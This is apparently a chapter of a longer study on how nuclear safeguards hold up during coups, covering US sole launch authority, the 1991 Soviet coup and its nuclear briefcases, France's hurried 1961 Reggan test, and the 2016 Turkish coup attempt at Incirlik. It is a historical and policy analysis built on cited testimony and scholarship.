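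Two-person rules assume that no single superior can direct both people, and this is the assumption that fails most seriously in a coup. Every launch crew receives its orders through the same command system. If plotters at a headquarters can send a message that passes authentication, they don't have to recruit any launch officers, because loyal officers will carry out the order.

Blair and colleagues describe how this could happen after a first, limited nuclear strike. A president who feared losing contact might release a universal unlock code to all launch crews and command posts, so that commanders could order more strikes quickly. Strategic Command, which directs American nuclear forces, and the Pentagon's command centre could then transmit orders that the president had not approved. Two Minuteman crews could also launch on their own. Cancelling the code would often take a full day at a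 missile base, and longer for submarines, some of which might need weeks to return to port. This danger arises in a war that has already turned nuclear, so it is much less relevant to a peacetime coup, but it shows that the two-person rule protects far less once lower levels of command hold the codes.

### No second vote for the president

To order a strike, the president contacts the Pentagon's command centre. The duty officer reads out a sequence of letters, and the president replies with the response from a card. If the response is correct, the centre sends the order directly to the crews. Other people authenticate and transmit the order, but the procedure confirms only the president's identity and does not require anyone else to approve the decision.

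Because the president has sole authority to order a nuclear strike, the Department of Defense instruction counts a nuclear detonation that the president has not authorized as deliberate unauthorized use. A strike that the president orders unlawfully is therefore outside the main danger that the safeguards address. Officers have a duty to refuse a plainly illegal order, but they would have to recognize it as illegal within minutes from a short coded message, and enough of them would have to refuse at the same time.

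In 1973 Major Harold Hering, an Air Force officer training to launch Minuteman missiles, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the training and later discharged him. Authenticating the order could not settle the matter, because a valid code is no evidence of the sender's state of mind. But if every launch officer first had to be satisfied about the president's judgement, nobody could count on the missiles in an attack. Somebody ought to check the president's state of mind before an order reaches the crew, yet no one was responsible for doing so.

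Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, argued that safeguards cannot reliably restrain the top of government. The people who operate the safeguards take orders from the top, and a president can dismiss many of those who object.

### The case for one vote and the case for two

Speed is the most familiar argument for sole authority. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between continents, and one from a nearby submarine would take less. A president who wanted to launch the land-based missiles before an attack destroyed them would have only minutes to decide. A second voter might be hard to reach or dead. Unless that person had a chain of successors like the president's, an enemy could prevent a launch by killing one official. Defenders of sole authority also argue that it protects civilian control. If a general held the second vote, the armed forces could veto an elected president's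 decisions. A safeguard against one kind of seizure of power would then give more power to the people best placed to attempt another.

These arguments are strongest for retaliation. They are much weaker when the United States would use nuclear weapons first, because a president considering that usually has time to consult. Submarines also reduce the need for haste, since they can retaliate after an attack. The civilian-control argument counts against giving the vote to a general, but not against giving it to another elected official.

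Most proposals for change therefore deal only with first use. Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman suggested in 2018 that the secretary of defense should certify that a first-use order is authentic and the attorney general that it is legal. The check would be quick, and it would have someone with the standing to ask Hering's question ask it. But the president appoints both officials and can dismiss them, so the scheme would restrain a rash president better than one who had planned a self-coup and filled both posts with loyalists.

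Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu have repeatedly introduced a bill, including in 2025, that would forbid a nuclear first strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorized the strike. Members of Congress do not owe their seats to the president, so their consent would be a more independent check, though a far slower one. By late 2026 Congress had not enacted the bill. Even if the bill became law, the command centre would still be technically able to transmit an order that violated it. Congress's consent would be binding in practice only if the missiles or their crews needed a launch code that the president could not supply alone.

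### Which seizures the rule stops

The two-person rule works well against one disloyal insider and fairly well against a single crew, which would also need the unlock code and would have to keep its launch command from being inhibited. The rule becomes less effective as plotters gain control of higher headquarters, and it offers almost no protection against people who can issue a valid order.

The two-person rule also does little to stop troops who want to carry weapons away rather than launch them, since two technicians cannot hold off a company of soldiers. The U.S. Air Force instruction allows departures from the rule in an emergency that immediately threatens people or the security of a weapon. A coup would be such an emergency, so a rebel commander could claim to be moving the weapons to protect them. Intruders might also have outnumbered a launch crew. Elliott, drawing on Blair's work,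 notes that as many as eight visitors might once have been in a launch centre with a crew of two, although security has improved since.

Like the other nuclear controls, the two-person rule is weak against a self-coup. The United States has been able to tolerate this weakness partly because a nuclear strike is a poor way to take over one's own country. But a leader could use armed robots to occupy a parliament or arrest its members, so sole authority over them would be much more dangerous to the constitution than sole authority over nuclear weapons.

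## The August 1991 Soviet coup and the nuclear briefcases

On 18 August 1991 a group of senior Soviet officials confined President Mikhail Gorbachev to his holiday house at Foros, in Crimea, and tried for three days to govern in his place. The group, which called itself the State Committee on the State of Emergency, included the vice president, the prime minister, the defence minister and the chairman of the KGB, the Soviet security service. They wanted to stop Gorbachev from signing a treaty, planned for 20 August, that would have given the Soviet republics more autonomy.

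The plotters were near the top of the chain of command, where coded locks and two-person rules give the least protection. One of them, the defence minister, had his own nuclear briefcase.

### What the briefcase does

The Cheget, the Soviet nuclear briefcase, is a portable terminal through which its user can confer with other leaders and take part in authorizing a nuclear strike. It does not fire weapons itself. The Soviet Union introduced it in 1983 and by 1991 had issued one each to the president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff, the body that directs the armed forces. A communications network called Kazbek connected the three terminals through a central command post run by the General Staff.

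*The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter of Pavel Podvig's book on the Russian arsenal, reconstructs how the leaders would have responded to a surprise attack:

1. Satellites detect missile launches, and a warning signal activates the Kazbek terminals.
2. The president issues a preliminary command, which connects the links of the command system so that a launch order can pass through them.
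3. Radars confirm the attack, and the president decides whether to strike back, on the advice of the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff.
4. The central command post sends the launch order to the forces, with the codes that authenticate it and release the weapons.

The system would not accept a launch order without a "missile attack" signal. For a first strike, someone at the central command post would have had to generate a false signal by hand, on the orders of both the president and the defence minister. The military could therefore stop a president who wanted to start a nuclear war alone, whereas the American system does not allow the military to do this.

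The Soviets also had a procedure for retaliating after the leader's death. The command post could launch with its own codes if it had lost contact with the president, sensors had recorded nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, and the president had given permission in advance. The chapter's account is a reconstruction from a handful of open publications, so the details are uncertain.

Gennady Pavlov, a Soviet specialist with 30 years' experience of nuclear systems, described even stricter rules to a US Senate subcommittee that September. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet ICBMs Called Secure During Coup*, Pavlov said that all three briefcase holders had to authorize a strike and that the commanders of the rocket forces, air force and navy also had to approve it, except in retaliation, when launching would be "more automatic". Pavlov and Bruce Blair, who testified alongside him,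 said that every Soviet long-range weapon, including those on submarines, had a coded lock.

### From 16:32 on 18 August

The best evidence about the president's briefcase is the testimony of the officers who looked after it. Valentin Stepankov and Yevgeny Lisov, who prosecuted the plotters, published this testimony in a book. *Adventures of the "Nuclear Briefcase"* (Tsypkin, 2004) translates the main passages.

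Nine officers had gone to Crimea with Gorbachev's terminal. Three at a time kept a 24-hour watch in a guesthouse about 100 metres from the president's. The other six lived in a military holiday home in a nearby town, without a radio, television or telephone. The officers took orders only from the president, but KGB guards decided who could enter or leave the grounds.

At 16:32 on 18 August every line in the guesthouse failed, and the television went blank. Only a radio telephone to a local government exchange still worked. Lieutenant Colonel Vladimir Kirillov, who commanded the watch, used it to ask for his headquarters in Moscow, but staff at the exchange said they had no contact with anyone. Three minutes later they described the problem as "a breakdown".

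At about 16:40 a KGB general took Kirillov to see General Valentin Varennikov, the commander of the Soviet ground forces, who had come to Foros with the plotters' delegation. Varennikov told him that the lines were supposed to be off and would stay off for 24 hours, and that the president knew. The exchange stopped answering after 17:00. Kirillov then tried the head of the KGB's bodyguard directorate, who told him it was none of his business and to keep working. The direct line to Gorbachev was dead too. By 17:25 the delegation had left, but the KGB general stayed to control the site.

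Colonel Viktor Boldyrev, who commanded the General Staff division that ran the president's terminal, heard about the fault in Moscow some time after 17:00. According to The Moscow Times' *Whose Nuclear Button?*, he asked someone to look into it and went home. At 7:45 the next morning, a duty officer told him that a rock slide near Foros had damaged the cable. Boldyrev had already heard the plotters' announcement on the radio, and he testified that he understood the explanation was false.

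Boldyrev tried to call his officers, but the government exchange in Yalta refused to connect him. At 8:30 his superior, General Denisov, ordered him to bring the terminal and its crew back to Moscow. Boldyrev could not pass on the order until Denisov had made a call and a deputy chairman of the KGB had allowed the General Staff to speak to its own nuclear officers.

Meanwhile, the commander of the whole group, Colonel Vasilyev, arrived at the gates of the dacha for the morning change of watch, unaware of what had happened. A border guard officer turned him away but gave him a transistor radio, on which Vasilyev and his men heard a report that Gorbachev was too ill to govern. They knew he was in good health and was due to fly to Moscow that day.

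The watch left the dacha with the terminal by 14:00. At 19:40 all the officers took off for Moscow in the president's aircraft. Someone had erased the terminal's magnetic memory, so it was useless. At the airport the officers handed it to the General Staff, along with their pistols.

Two other accounts contradict the watch officers' testimony. According to Russian Life (2016), Gorbachev's chief of staff, Valery Boldin, walked out with the briefcase on 18 August. Nikolai Sokov, in his chapter of the collection edited by Sokolski and Tertrais, writes that Boldyrev flew to Crimea to fetch it himself, though the officers testified that he gave his orders by telephone. Sokov also writes that Gorbachev spent about 73 hours without a working terminal. The Moscow Times reported that Gorbachev regained it only after landing in Moscow in the early hours of 22 August, which would make the gap closer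 to 80 hours.

### Could anyone still launch?

As the coup collapsed, US and Soviet officials offered reassurances about nuclear weapons. On 21 August the Soviet foreign minister, Alexander Bessmertnykh, said that the missile forces had stayed under the control of "the competent bodies", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bush, Soviet Official Offer Reassurances on A-Arms* (1991). He did not say which bodies had that authority while Gorbachev was held prisoner. On 2 September Senator Sam Nunn asked Gorbachev whether he had kept control of the weapons. Gorbachev answered "Absolutely", but also promised additional measures. Nunn was not reassured, according to the National Security Archive (2021), which published the record of their talk. Gorbachev had no line to the command post during his captivity, so he could not have known at the time whether the weapons were under control.

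Others were alarmed. Roald Sagdeyev, a former director of the Soviet space research programme, told the Los Angeles Times (*Several Experts Say Coup Raised Scary Questions on Nuclear Controls*, 1991) that the chief of the General Staff could launch by combining the president's codes with the defence minister's. He thought the plotters had probably obtained both. Later accounts did not settle the matter.

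| Claim | Who made it | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Losing the president's terminal disabled the whole system | Boldyrev, who ran the terminal | He went home after hearing of the fault |
| The General Staff could launch without the president | Yuri Maslyukov, head of the Soviet Military-Industrial Commission | He was speaking of retaliation only |
| The plotters gained full access to the command system | Sokov | The terminals' exact functions are secret |
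| Operators in Moscow deactivated the other two terminals | Tsypkin, citing the Russian specialist Valery Yarynich | The time of the deactivation is unclear |
| The chief of the General Staff changed the codes, making all three briefcases useless | General Mikhail Moiseyev, who held that post | He had reason to distance himself from the coup |

The first two claims may both be true. Boldyrev was probably describing the normal procedure, which began with the president's terminal, while Maslyukov was describing what would happen after an attack. Boldyrev's decision to go home fits this reading, since he would hardly have left if he thought the Soviet Union could no longer retaliate. Stepankov went further and concluded that top generals of the army and the KGB had controlled the nuclear forces all along, and that the briefcase was not essential.

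Sokov makes the most worrying claim, that the coup left the defence minister, Marshal Dmitri Yazov, and Moiseyev able to order a retaliatory nuclear launch. In his account, the president's terminal had priority, and the other two normally let their users only confer and advise. Those two could be used to order a launch if a preliminary order had already put the system on heightened alert and the president's terminal had been out of contact for an extended period. The plotters met the second condition by cutting Gorbachev's lines. Sokov concludes that Yazov and Moiseyev then had fully working terminals, and that they could raise the alert level and order a retaliatory launch if the early-warning system registered an attack. He does not know whether they could have launched without such a warning.

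The first condition is the difficulty, because under normal rules the preliminary order had to come from the president, and Gorbachev gave none. Sokov thinks that one of the two men used his terminal to raise the alert on 19 August. But the General Staff could order some of the steps to higher readiness through ordinary channels, so an alert does not prove that anyone had taken over the president's powers within Kazbek.

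Even the number of plotters with briefcases is uncertain. Tsypkin counts Moiseyev as a supporter of the coup. The Los Angeles Times had too, but printed a correction the next day saying that his support had not been established. Gorbachev, who had just named Moiseyev defence minister, said that Moiseyev was not involved. If Moiseyev was loyal, or was waiting to see who won, the plotters had only Yazov's terminal.

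### The commanders' agreement

Blair told the Senate subcommittee that the commanders of the rocket forces, the air force and the navy "decided among themselves to disobey any launch orders from the coup plotters". General Yuri Maksimov commanded the rocket forces and General Yevgeny Shaposhnikov the air force. Tsypkin also reports the agreement, citing what he calls well-informed sources, and says all three men doubted the coup would succeed.

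If Pavlov was right that the three commanders had to approve a strike, their refusal would have blocked one. But Blair had also described a system, built in the early 1980s, that let the top leadership bypass the entire chain of command and fire some missiles from their silos by remote control. The commanders' refusal would have done little to stop such a launch unless they could physically interrupt the signal.

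Tsypkin writes that the agreement also concerned switching the command system to manual mode, but his sentence could mean either that the commanders planned to make the switch or that they meant to stop the plotters from making it. The first reading makes more sense if the commanders feared a remote launch, since in manual mode human crews would again have had to carry out the launch order.

It is also unclear why Maksimov changed his missiles' alert status. According to Sokov, the Emergency Committee put the entire nuclear arsenal on high alert on the morning of 19 August and relaxed the alert around midday. If so, Maksimov's forces raised their readiness on the orders of men he had agreed, or would soon agree, to disobey. He may have thought an alert was harmless as long as he could still refuse to launch. A change to manual control would instead have been a precaution against the plotters.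 Both changes could also have happened within hours of each other, and an outside observer would have had trouble telling whether Maksimov was obeying the plotters or resisting them.

Sokov's evidence for the alert comes from two accounts. A former submarine commander said all the strategic submarines of the Northern Fleet went on alert, including those at the pier, which could fire from the surface. A navigator at an air base near Khabarovsk, in the Soviet Far East, said custodial troops loaded nuclear weapons onto his regiment's Su-24M bombers at 7:00 Moscow time, for the first time he could remember. Each crew received one envelope with codes for arming the weapons and another with its target, and had to be ready to take off within an hour. After an hour, the regiment dropped to four hours' readiness.

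If the navigator's account is accurate, a single order put the codes and the weapons in the same aircraft during a coup. The regiment was under Shaposhnikov, who opposed the coup most openly of the three commanders, and Sokov infers that he could not stop the order because it came from above him. That would seriously weaken the commanders' agreement as a safeguard. However, the account is one anonymous recollection, and it is hard to reconcile with the Bush administration's statement that there "was never any concern about a nuclear threat of any kind". Washington might have missed an hour's activity at one air base, but an alert across the whole Soviet arsenal should have been easier to notice.

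The agreement also left out the ground forces, which had their own short-range nuclear weapons. Their commander, Varennikov, had told Kirillov at Foros that the lines were meant to be off. Pavlov thought that the Soviet Union's 15,000 or so tactical weapons were in greater danger than its long-range missiles because they had fewer locks and were easier to move. Sagdeyev was less worried about them because the army generally kept the warheads away from their launchers. Varennikov would have needed the cooperation of the separate directorate that held the warheads, and its attitude to the coup is unknown. The Khabarovsk story, if true, suggests that the directorate followed orders from the top.

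### Why the vice president had no terminal

Vice President Gennady Yanayev was the plotters' acting president. According to Blair's research, which Tsypkin summarizes, Soviet rules called for the military to activate a backup Cheget for the vice president if the president died or lost office. There is no evidence that Yanayev ever received one, and Yarynich writes that he was denied access to the Kazbek network.

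No device prevented the military from activating the backup. The officers responsible would have had to accept Yanayev as president, which was risky on 19 August. His claim depended on parliament, whose speaker had talked with the plotters but refused to join their committee. Elsewhere in Moscow, Boris Yeltsin, the elected president of the Russian republic, was openly resisting. Yanayev also inspired little confidence. His hands shook at his televised press conference, and Tsypkin says he was drunk throughout the coup. An officer who gave him a terminal could expect to be held responsible if Gorbachev or Yeltsin won.

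So the officers waited to see who would win. Ordinary soldiers decide whether to join a coup by making the same guess, and in this case it worked against the plotters. A more convincing vice president might have changed that. If parliament had quickly endorsed a sober and popular successor, the same rules would have required the officers to hand over the terminal, even though the president was healthy and under arrest.

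### Why nobody used the weapons

The coup ended without a nuclear launch or, as far as is known, an attempt at one. There are three possible explanations, with very different implications for anyone who wants to copy the Soviet system.

One view is that the technical barriers held. Kramer (1991), in *Warheads and Soviet Chaos*, published weeks after the coup, pointed out that a Soviet launch needed two sets of codes, held by different authorities and entered in stages. Any disruption to this sequence would make a launch harder, so taking the codes away from Gorbachev reduced the danger. Tsypkin agrees that the barriers made it "practically impossible" for one faction to seize control of the strategic weapons. This is plausible for a surprise first strike, which needed a false warning signal and cooperation from many people. It is less persuasive for retaliation, because the system let the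 military act when the president was silent. A false alarm during those three days could have been very dangerous, because the president's advice and authority were missing and an alert may have been under way.

The outcome can also be explained by what people did: the three commanders agreed to refuse, the operators shut down the terminals, and the General Staff did not give Yanayev one. Blair found it "unsettling" that the crucial obstacle was the opposition of individual commanders. He thought the plotters might still have managed a launch if the General Staff had given Yanayev a terminal and at least one commander had gone along. The technical and human explanations overlap, since deactivating a terminal is a technical barrier that somebody has to choose to put in place. That choice was possible only because the plotters had not replaced the people who made it.

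The simplest explanation is that the plotters did not want to use nuclear weapons. Kramer saw no hint that any of them had contemplated it. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Prosecutor Builds Case Against Coup Plotters*, the prosecutor, Stepankov, thought they were trying to preserve their personal power. A nuclear strike would not have helped them do that. The KGB chairman, Vladimir Kryuchkov, later wrote that they cut the lines to stop Gorbachev from calling Yeltsin or the American president. Their treatment of the briefcase also supports this explanation. If they had needed Gorbachev's codes, they would have taken them on the first afternoon. Instead, they left the briefcase in his compound for more than 21 hours after sealing the compound off, and the terminal's memory was blank by the time it reached Moscow.

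The third explanation deserves the most weight because it leaves the other two largely untested. The commanders never received a launch order to refuse, and no plotter is known to have tried to get past the codes. The strongest evidence that anyone tried to gain an advantage from the weapons is the reported alert, which Sokov interprets as a warning to the United States and its allies not to interfere. The plotters could have issued such a warning without being able to launch.

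*The botched coup that presaged the end of the Soviet Union* (Sebestyen, 2026) attributes the coup's failure to the army's refusal to fire on protesters. The rifles and tanks in Moscow needed no codes, so the decisive check on their use was whether soldiers would obey orders.

### The telephone lines

Tsypkin concludes that the weakness in the Soviet system was "political, not technical". The KGB guarded the president, controlled the grounds where his nuclear officers worked and ran their telephone lines, so it could cut him off without breaking a code or seizing the briefcase. The watch officers and their superiors in Moscow accepted this flagrant breach of the chain of command. Tsypkin attributes this to decades of fear of the secret police. Kirillov kept asking what was wrong, but there is no sign that he or Boldyrev raised a general alarm on the 18th. The officers were trained for a surprise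 American attack, and nobody seems to have told them what to do if their own government disconnected the president.

Blair later wrote in *The Plight of the Russian Military and Nuclear Control* that the designers of the Soviet command system had gone to extraordinary lengths to keep tight central control but had failed to anticipate coups. The omission shows in the rules for a silent president, which existed so that an enemy could not prevent retaliation by killing one man. The command post could not tell an arrested president from a dead one, and anyone who controlled the cables could silence him. In Sokov's account, three people were enough to do this and take over his nuclear powers. The chairman of the KGB isolated the president, while the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff held the terminals to which authority would pass.

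Any system that requires a leader's approval needs a rule for when the leader cannot be reached. If armed robots stopped whenever the president was out of contact, plotters could disable a loyal force by cutting a communications line. If authority passed to a deputy instead, the deputy would have a reason to cut the line. In 1991 the danger stayed small because the deputies did not want to launch nuclear weapons, but plotters would want to use armed robots in the capital.

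The reforms that followed changed who controlled the guards and the telephones. In September 1991 the government took the leaders' bodyguards away from the KGB. On 24 December Yeltsin, who was about to take over the briefcase, put government communications under another new agency. For a time, no single official controlled both. The nuclear command system itself stayed the same, as far as outsiders know, and a proposal by the Russian expert Alexei Arbatov to move the General Staff's terminal to the prime minister was not adopted. By 2004, according to Tsypkin, the service that protected the president had also absorbed his communications, so one agency again controlled both his guards and his telephone lines. That service reported to him alone and was independent of the KGB's main successor.

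## Nuclear weapons within reach of a coup: Algeria in 1961 and Turkey in 2016

The Soviet plotters cut a president off from his nuclear terminal, but nobody is known to have tried to seize a weapon. In two other failed coups, rebel officers were much closer to the weapons. In April 1961 four French generals took over Algiers while technicians in the Algerian desert were preparing a nuclear test. In July 2016 Turkish officers used an air base where the United States stored about 50 nuclear bombs. The French device had no coded lock and the American bombs did, so the two cases help show the difference between holding a nuclear weapon and being able to use it.

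### Two chains of command in the desert

Tertrais gives the fullest account of the French case in his chapter of the collection he edited with Sokolski. He worked from recent histories of the coup, a leaked official report on French nuclear testing, and the recollections of people who were at the site.

In early 1961 France had about 480,000 military personnel in Algeria, most of them conscripts, fighting a rebellion against French rule. President Charles de Gaulle had returned to power in 1958 with the help of officers who expected him to keep Algeria. In April 1961 he spoke for the first time of a sovereign Algerian state. General Maurice Challe, who had commanded the French forces in Algeria until the year before, then led a revolt with Generals Raoul Salan, Edmond Jouhaud and André Zeller. It began on the night of 21 April, and by the next morning the generals held Algiers and had the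 support of about 25,000 troops.

The nuclear test site was at Reggan, about 1,000 miles south of the coast, where staff were preparing France's fourth test, codenamed Gerboise verte ("green jerboa"). Colonel Celerier ran the base. He answered to a special weapons command in Paris for operations, but to the Sahara military command for defence and public order. General Jean Thiry, who ran the tests, headed the special weapons command and reported to the defence ministry and the French Atomic Energy Commission.

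Neither man reported directly to Algiers, which only supplied the base by air. But the Sahara command was still based in Algiers, because a move to Reggan planned in January had not yet happened. The rebels could therefore send the base orders through a command that Celerier was supposed to obey.

### 22 to 25 April 1961

Planners had first scheduled the test for 24 April or later, then postponed it to 1 May because the device needed more work. News of the coup reached Reggan at about 9:00 on Saturday 22 April. De Gaulle spent the morning with his prime minister, and by 11:30 officials in Paris were discussing an earlier date with the base. According to an Atomic Energy Commission document, the formal order to fire on or after the 24th came on Sunday. Another witness remembered the decision being made on Saturday.

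But Challe telephoned Thiry, a fellow air force general whom he knew well, and asked him not to set off his "little bomb" but to "keep it for us, it will always be useful". Thiry reportedly replied, "Yes, yes, we'll see." The story comes from the memoirs of Yves Rocard, a leading scientist in the French programme. Pierre Messmer, the defence minister at the time, said in 1992 that as far as he knew the rebels had not pressured anyone to stop the test.

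Thiry hesitated for about a day. Some accounts say he sided with the rebels at first, while others say he was only being vague with Challe. On Sunday afternoon, staff at the base learned that General Gustave Mentré, who commanded the Sahara region, had joined the revolt. Mentré's headquarters ordered every unit in the region to obey Challe, while the base's news bulletins quoted statements from both Paris and Algiers. Pierre Billaud, the Atomic Energy Commission's chief representative at the site, suspected that Thiry used a poor wind forecast for Monday as an excuse to wait and see who would win.

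The weather also mattered because each day was hotter than the last, and the heat was making the instruments unreliable. The technicians had to fire at dawn to get good optical measurements, so if they missed one morning, they had to wait a full day.

The troops on site were also a worry. The army had sent 424 soldiers to Reggan for an exercise to accompany the test, and some of the armoured units more or less openly favoured the rebels. On Sunday night they cheered the news of a possible coup in Paris. Celerier kept the armoured forces out in the desert sun on the pretext of an exercise. Jean Viard, who led the technical team, feared that the rebels would use the device as a bargaining chip and pressed Thiry to detonate it.

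On Monday Thiry confirmed the test for the next morning. Viard then sent an empty but heavily guarded convoy to the test tower, about 50 kilometres away. An engineer drove the core of the device there in his own Citroën 2CV, a small, cheap car. Another witness said the engineers chose the car simply for its soft suspension.

At 3:00 on Tuesday 25 April, the base cut its communications with Algiers so that Paris would be the first to announce the test. Thiry went ahead with it at 6:05, although sand was blowing across the site. Nobody at Reggan knew that the four generals had given up about four hours earlier.

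The explosion was a partial failure. A classified French report puts the yield at 0.7 to 1.2 kilotons, when the designers had expected 6 to 18. Billaud said the heat and sand had caused the device to start its chain reaction a few microseconds too early. The historian Jean-Damien Pô writes instead that the technicians had not finished preparing that part of the device when the order came. Both explanations suggest they fired it in a hurry.

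### Why France fired the device

The traditional explanation is that France destroyed the device to keep it from the rebels. It comes from Donald Brennan, an American strategist who wrote about the episode in 1968, and Leonard Spector, who retold it in a 1987 book. According to Arms Control Wonk's *A Nuclear Coup* (2012), Brennan's account was only two pages long and relied largely on one participant, whom he called "Dr. X". Spector thought the rebels might have controlled the base, but they never did.

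Brian Jenkins, a terrorism expert at the RAND Corporation, rejected the story in 2008 because former French officials had convinced him that it never happened. He later returned to the case in a book, *When Armies Divide*. *A New Book from Brian Michael Jenkins* (Orr, 2013) introduces the book by saying that the rebels "conceivably might have ended up with a nuclear device", so Jenkins's dismissal is no longer a good reason to ignore the episode.

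Tertrais argues that the timing was partly political, and he separates de Gaulle's decision from Thiry's. De Gaulle moved the test forward, and Messmer and two other men who worked for the government at the time later told a journalist that he wanted to show the rebels and the world that he was still in charge. If he had mainly feared that the rebels would capture the device, he could have ordered the base to destroy it immediately. Instead, the staff waited for dawn and carried out the planned military exercises and other experiments. Thiry, who chose the day, had more reason to worry about the troops around him, and he went ahead in bad weather at least partly for security.

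This reading fits the evidence best, because it explains why the French hurried the test but still waited three days. But the evidence about motives is weak. Messmer, one of the three witnesses to de Gaulle's intentions, also claimed that, without asking de Gaulle, he had told the base to keep to the planned date. Pelopidas (2019), in *France*, warns that such testimony is unusually hard to check. France has no freedom of information act, and a 2008 law lets the government keep documents on making and handling nuclear weapons permanently secret. Accounts that look independent may all come from the same few insiders. Tertrais relies heavily on three of them, Billaud, Rocard and a young officer named Jean Bellec.

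### What the rebels could have done with it

The device at Reggan was an experiment rather than a weapon. The staff stored its core and its explosives 200 to 300 metres apart. Automatic machinery in the test tower would assemble the device, and the military held the key that started the machinery. To use the device anywhere else, the rebels would have had to design new ways of assembling and detonating it. With the engineers' help, they could have detonated it in the tower whenever they chose. That would have proved that they controlled the site, but it would not have hurt their enemies.

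The rebels do not seem to have tried hard to get the device. Billaud, who would be in charge of it, was flying to Reggan when his aircraft received an order to land in Algiers. A rebel unit checked his papers and those of a colleague, then let both men continue to the test site. The head of the rebels' radio station later wrote that on 22 April someone told him the device was still in a military warehouse in the port of Algiers, waiting for transport. When he asked about it, an official said that it had already reached Reggan.

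To take the base by force, the rebels would have had to fly perhaps 1,000 to 1,500 men into the desert, when they needed the six regiments loyal to them to hold the coastal cities. It made more sense to win the coup first, since the base would probably have obeyed them afterward. If Thiry had kept the device for Challe, the rebels might have gotten it without a fight, but the revolt collapsed so soon that having it would probably have made no difference.

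France later relied less on one general's choice. According to the official account, as reported by Pelopidas, no French nuclear weapon can now detonate without a code that the defence minister's staff control. A special branch of the gendarmerie, a military police force, guards the warheads for aircraft, and the air force cannot take one without its agreement.

### A sealed base in Turkey

Incirlik is a Turkish air base in the south of the country. American forces also use it, and in 2016 they were flying missions from there against the Islamic State group in Syria and Iraq. On the night of 15 July, part of the Turkish military tried to overthrow President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. Roth's *Nuclear Security in Turkey* quotes Mark Fitzpatrick of the International Institute for Strategic Studies as saying that the Turkish base commander, General Bekir Ercan Van, used assets at Incirlik to fuel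 the F-16s that bombed the parliament in Ankara.

The government responded by closing the airspace, cutting off the base's electricity and arresting Van. Fortune (2016) reported that police arrested ten other soldiers and a police officer, while Business Insider's *50 H-bombs are 'waiting to be used or misused'* reported the arrests of Van and 11 other officers. DW's *Turkey's Incirlik air base 'sealed off'* (2016) reported on 16 July that local authorities had also stopped people from entering or leaving the base. WGBH's *Power finally restored at Turkey's key air base for US operations* (2017) says that this restriction lasted several hours.

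Sources disagree about when the power failed. Business Insider gives 7:30 on Saturday morning. But Colonel David Trucksa, an American commander at Incirlik, remembered it going out just after he learned of the coup from television, while some of his aircraft were still in the air. His account appears in *Interviews Reveal Chaos at Incirlik on Night of Coup Attempt in Turkey* (2016), which also reports that flights resumed on Sunday. A defence official told Air & Space Forces Magazine that flights were "intermittent" for several days. The base ran on generators until mains power returned on 22 July, about six days after the cut.

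The American military said the bombs were never in danger. According to Fighter Sweep, a military aviation site, a spokesman for US European Command said that all American assets in Turkey were under control and that "there was no attempt to challenge that status". He had an obvious reason to be reassuring, but no evidence has emerged that the plotters approached the bombs.

### How long the vaults and locks would have held

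The United States does not confirm how many nuclear bombs it keeps in Turkey. *U.S. Nuclear Weapons in Turkey* (Woolf, 2016), a briefing for the US Congress, cites unofficial reports of about 50 air-dropped B61 bombs. American troops guarded them in vaults beneath the aircraft shelters, inside a double fence with cameras and intrusion detectors that the base had upgraded in 2015. Each bomb was about 12 feet long and hard to move without the right equipment, and reportedly had a permissive action link.

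Like other use controls, the vaults and locks only had to delay intruders until security forces could respond. Some experts thought a determined group with inside help could eventually get into the vaults, disable the locks and possibly use a bomb. But the group would have to do this while American and NATO forces were using deadly force to get the weapon back, and Woolf considered its chance of success extremely low.

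No public source says how long the vaults and locks would have delayed the rebels. The coup failed overnight, so even a short delay would probably have been enough. In a longer struggle, the security of the weapons would have depended on how quickly American reinforcements could reach the base. The Turkish government had closed the airspace and the gates to stop the rebels, and the same measures could have kept reinforcements out. A Turkish government could also take these steps in a dispute with Washington, and the American guards would then face the Turkish state rather than a few mutinous officers.

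The bombs still appear to be at Incirlik. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026*, estimate that 20 to 30 are there, and that a newer model, the B61-12, has replaced the older bombs across Europe. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Arsenal and Missile Types* mentions unconfirmed reports that the United States removed the weapons after the coup attempt. Kristensen and colleagues think they remain, because construction at the storage sites has continued and officials from the air force's nuclear office visited the base in 2023 to discuss its nuclear mission.

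In 2019, American officials reviewed plans for an emergency evacuation of the bombs, according to a New York Times report that Kristensen and colleagues cite. Turkey does not let the United States permanently base aircraft at Incirlik to deliver the bombs, so those aircraft would have to fly in during a crisis. Transport aircraft evacuating the bombs would also need access to the base, and in July 2016 the Turkish government closed the airspace within hours of the coup attempt.

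### Holding a weapon and being able to use it

Incirlik was the safer of the two sites, mainly because the security of its bombs did not depend on the local commander's loyalty. Van joined the coup, but he had neither custody of the bombs nor the codes. At Reggan, Thiry could have let the plotters take the device by doing nothing.

| | Reggan, 1961 | Incirlik, 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon | One unassembled test device | About 50 complete bombs |
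| Coded lock | None | Reportedly one on each bomb |
| Who held the weapon | French officers and engineers, some of uncertain loyalty | American troops |
| Local commander | Hesitated, then obeyed Paris | Joined the coup |
| What rebels would have needed to set it off | The key and the engineers' help | A way past the guards, vaults and locks |

The United States could protect the Incirlik bombs in this way because the bombs were its own and its troops had no part in Turkish politics. A state guarding its own weapons at home cannot easily find guards who have no part in its politics. At most, it can give custody to a separate force, as France did with the gendarmes, but that force may also take sides in a coup.

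### What a locked weapon is still worth

A faction that captures a nuclear weapon without its codes can still bargain with it if opponents fear that the weapon might work. In a 1978 article, the political scientist Lewis Dunn predicted that access to nuclear weapons in coup-prone states could become "a sought-after source of power and bargaining leverage". Suppose a government thinks there is a 1 percent chance that rebels can detonate a bomb that would kill 100,000 people. The expected toll is 1,000 deaths, which might be enough to win the rebels safe passage or an amnesty. A good lock reduces the threat only as far as the government trusts the lock, and the secrecy that protects its design also makes it harder to reassure the public.

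Someone may also gain leverage by threatening to seize a nuclear site. Tertrais mentions a possible example from China's Cultural Revolution. In late 1966, the Communist Party boss of Xinjiang is believed to have hinted that he might take over China's nuclear test site, which is in that region. Rebels who held a weapon could also use it as a shield, since an army would hesitate to shell a building with a nuclear bomb inside.

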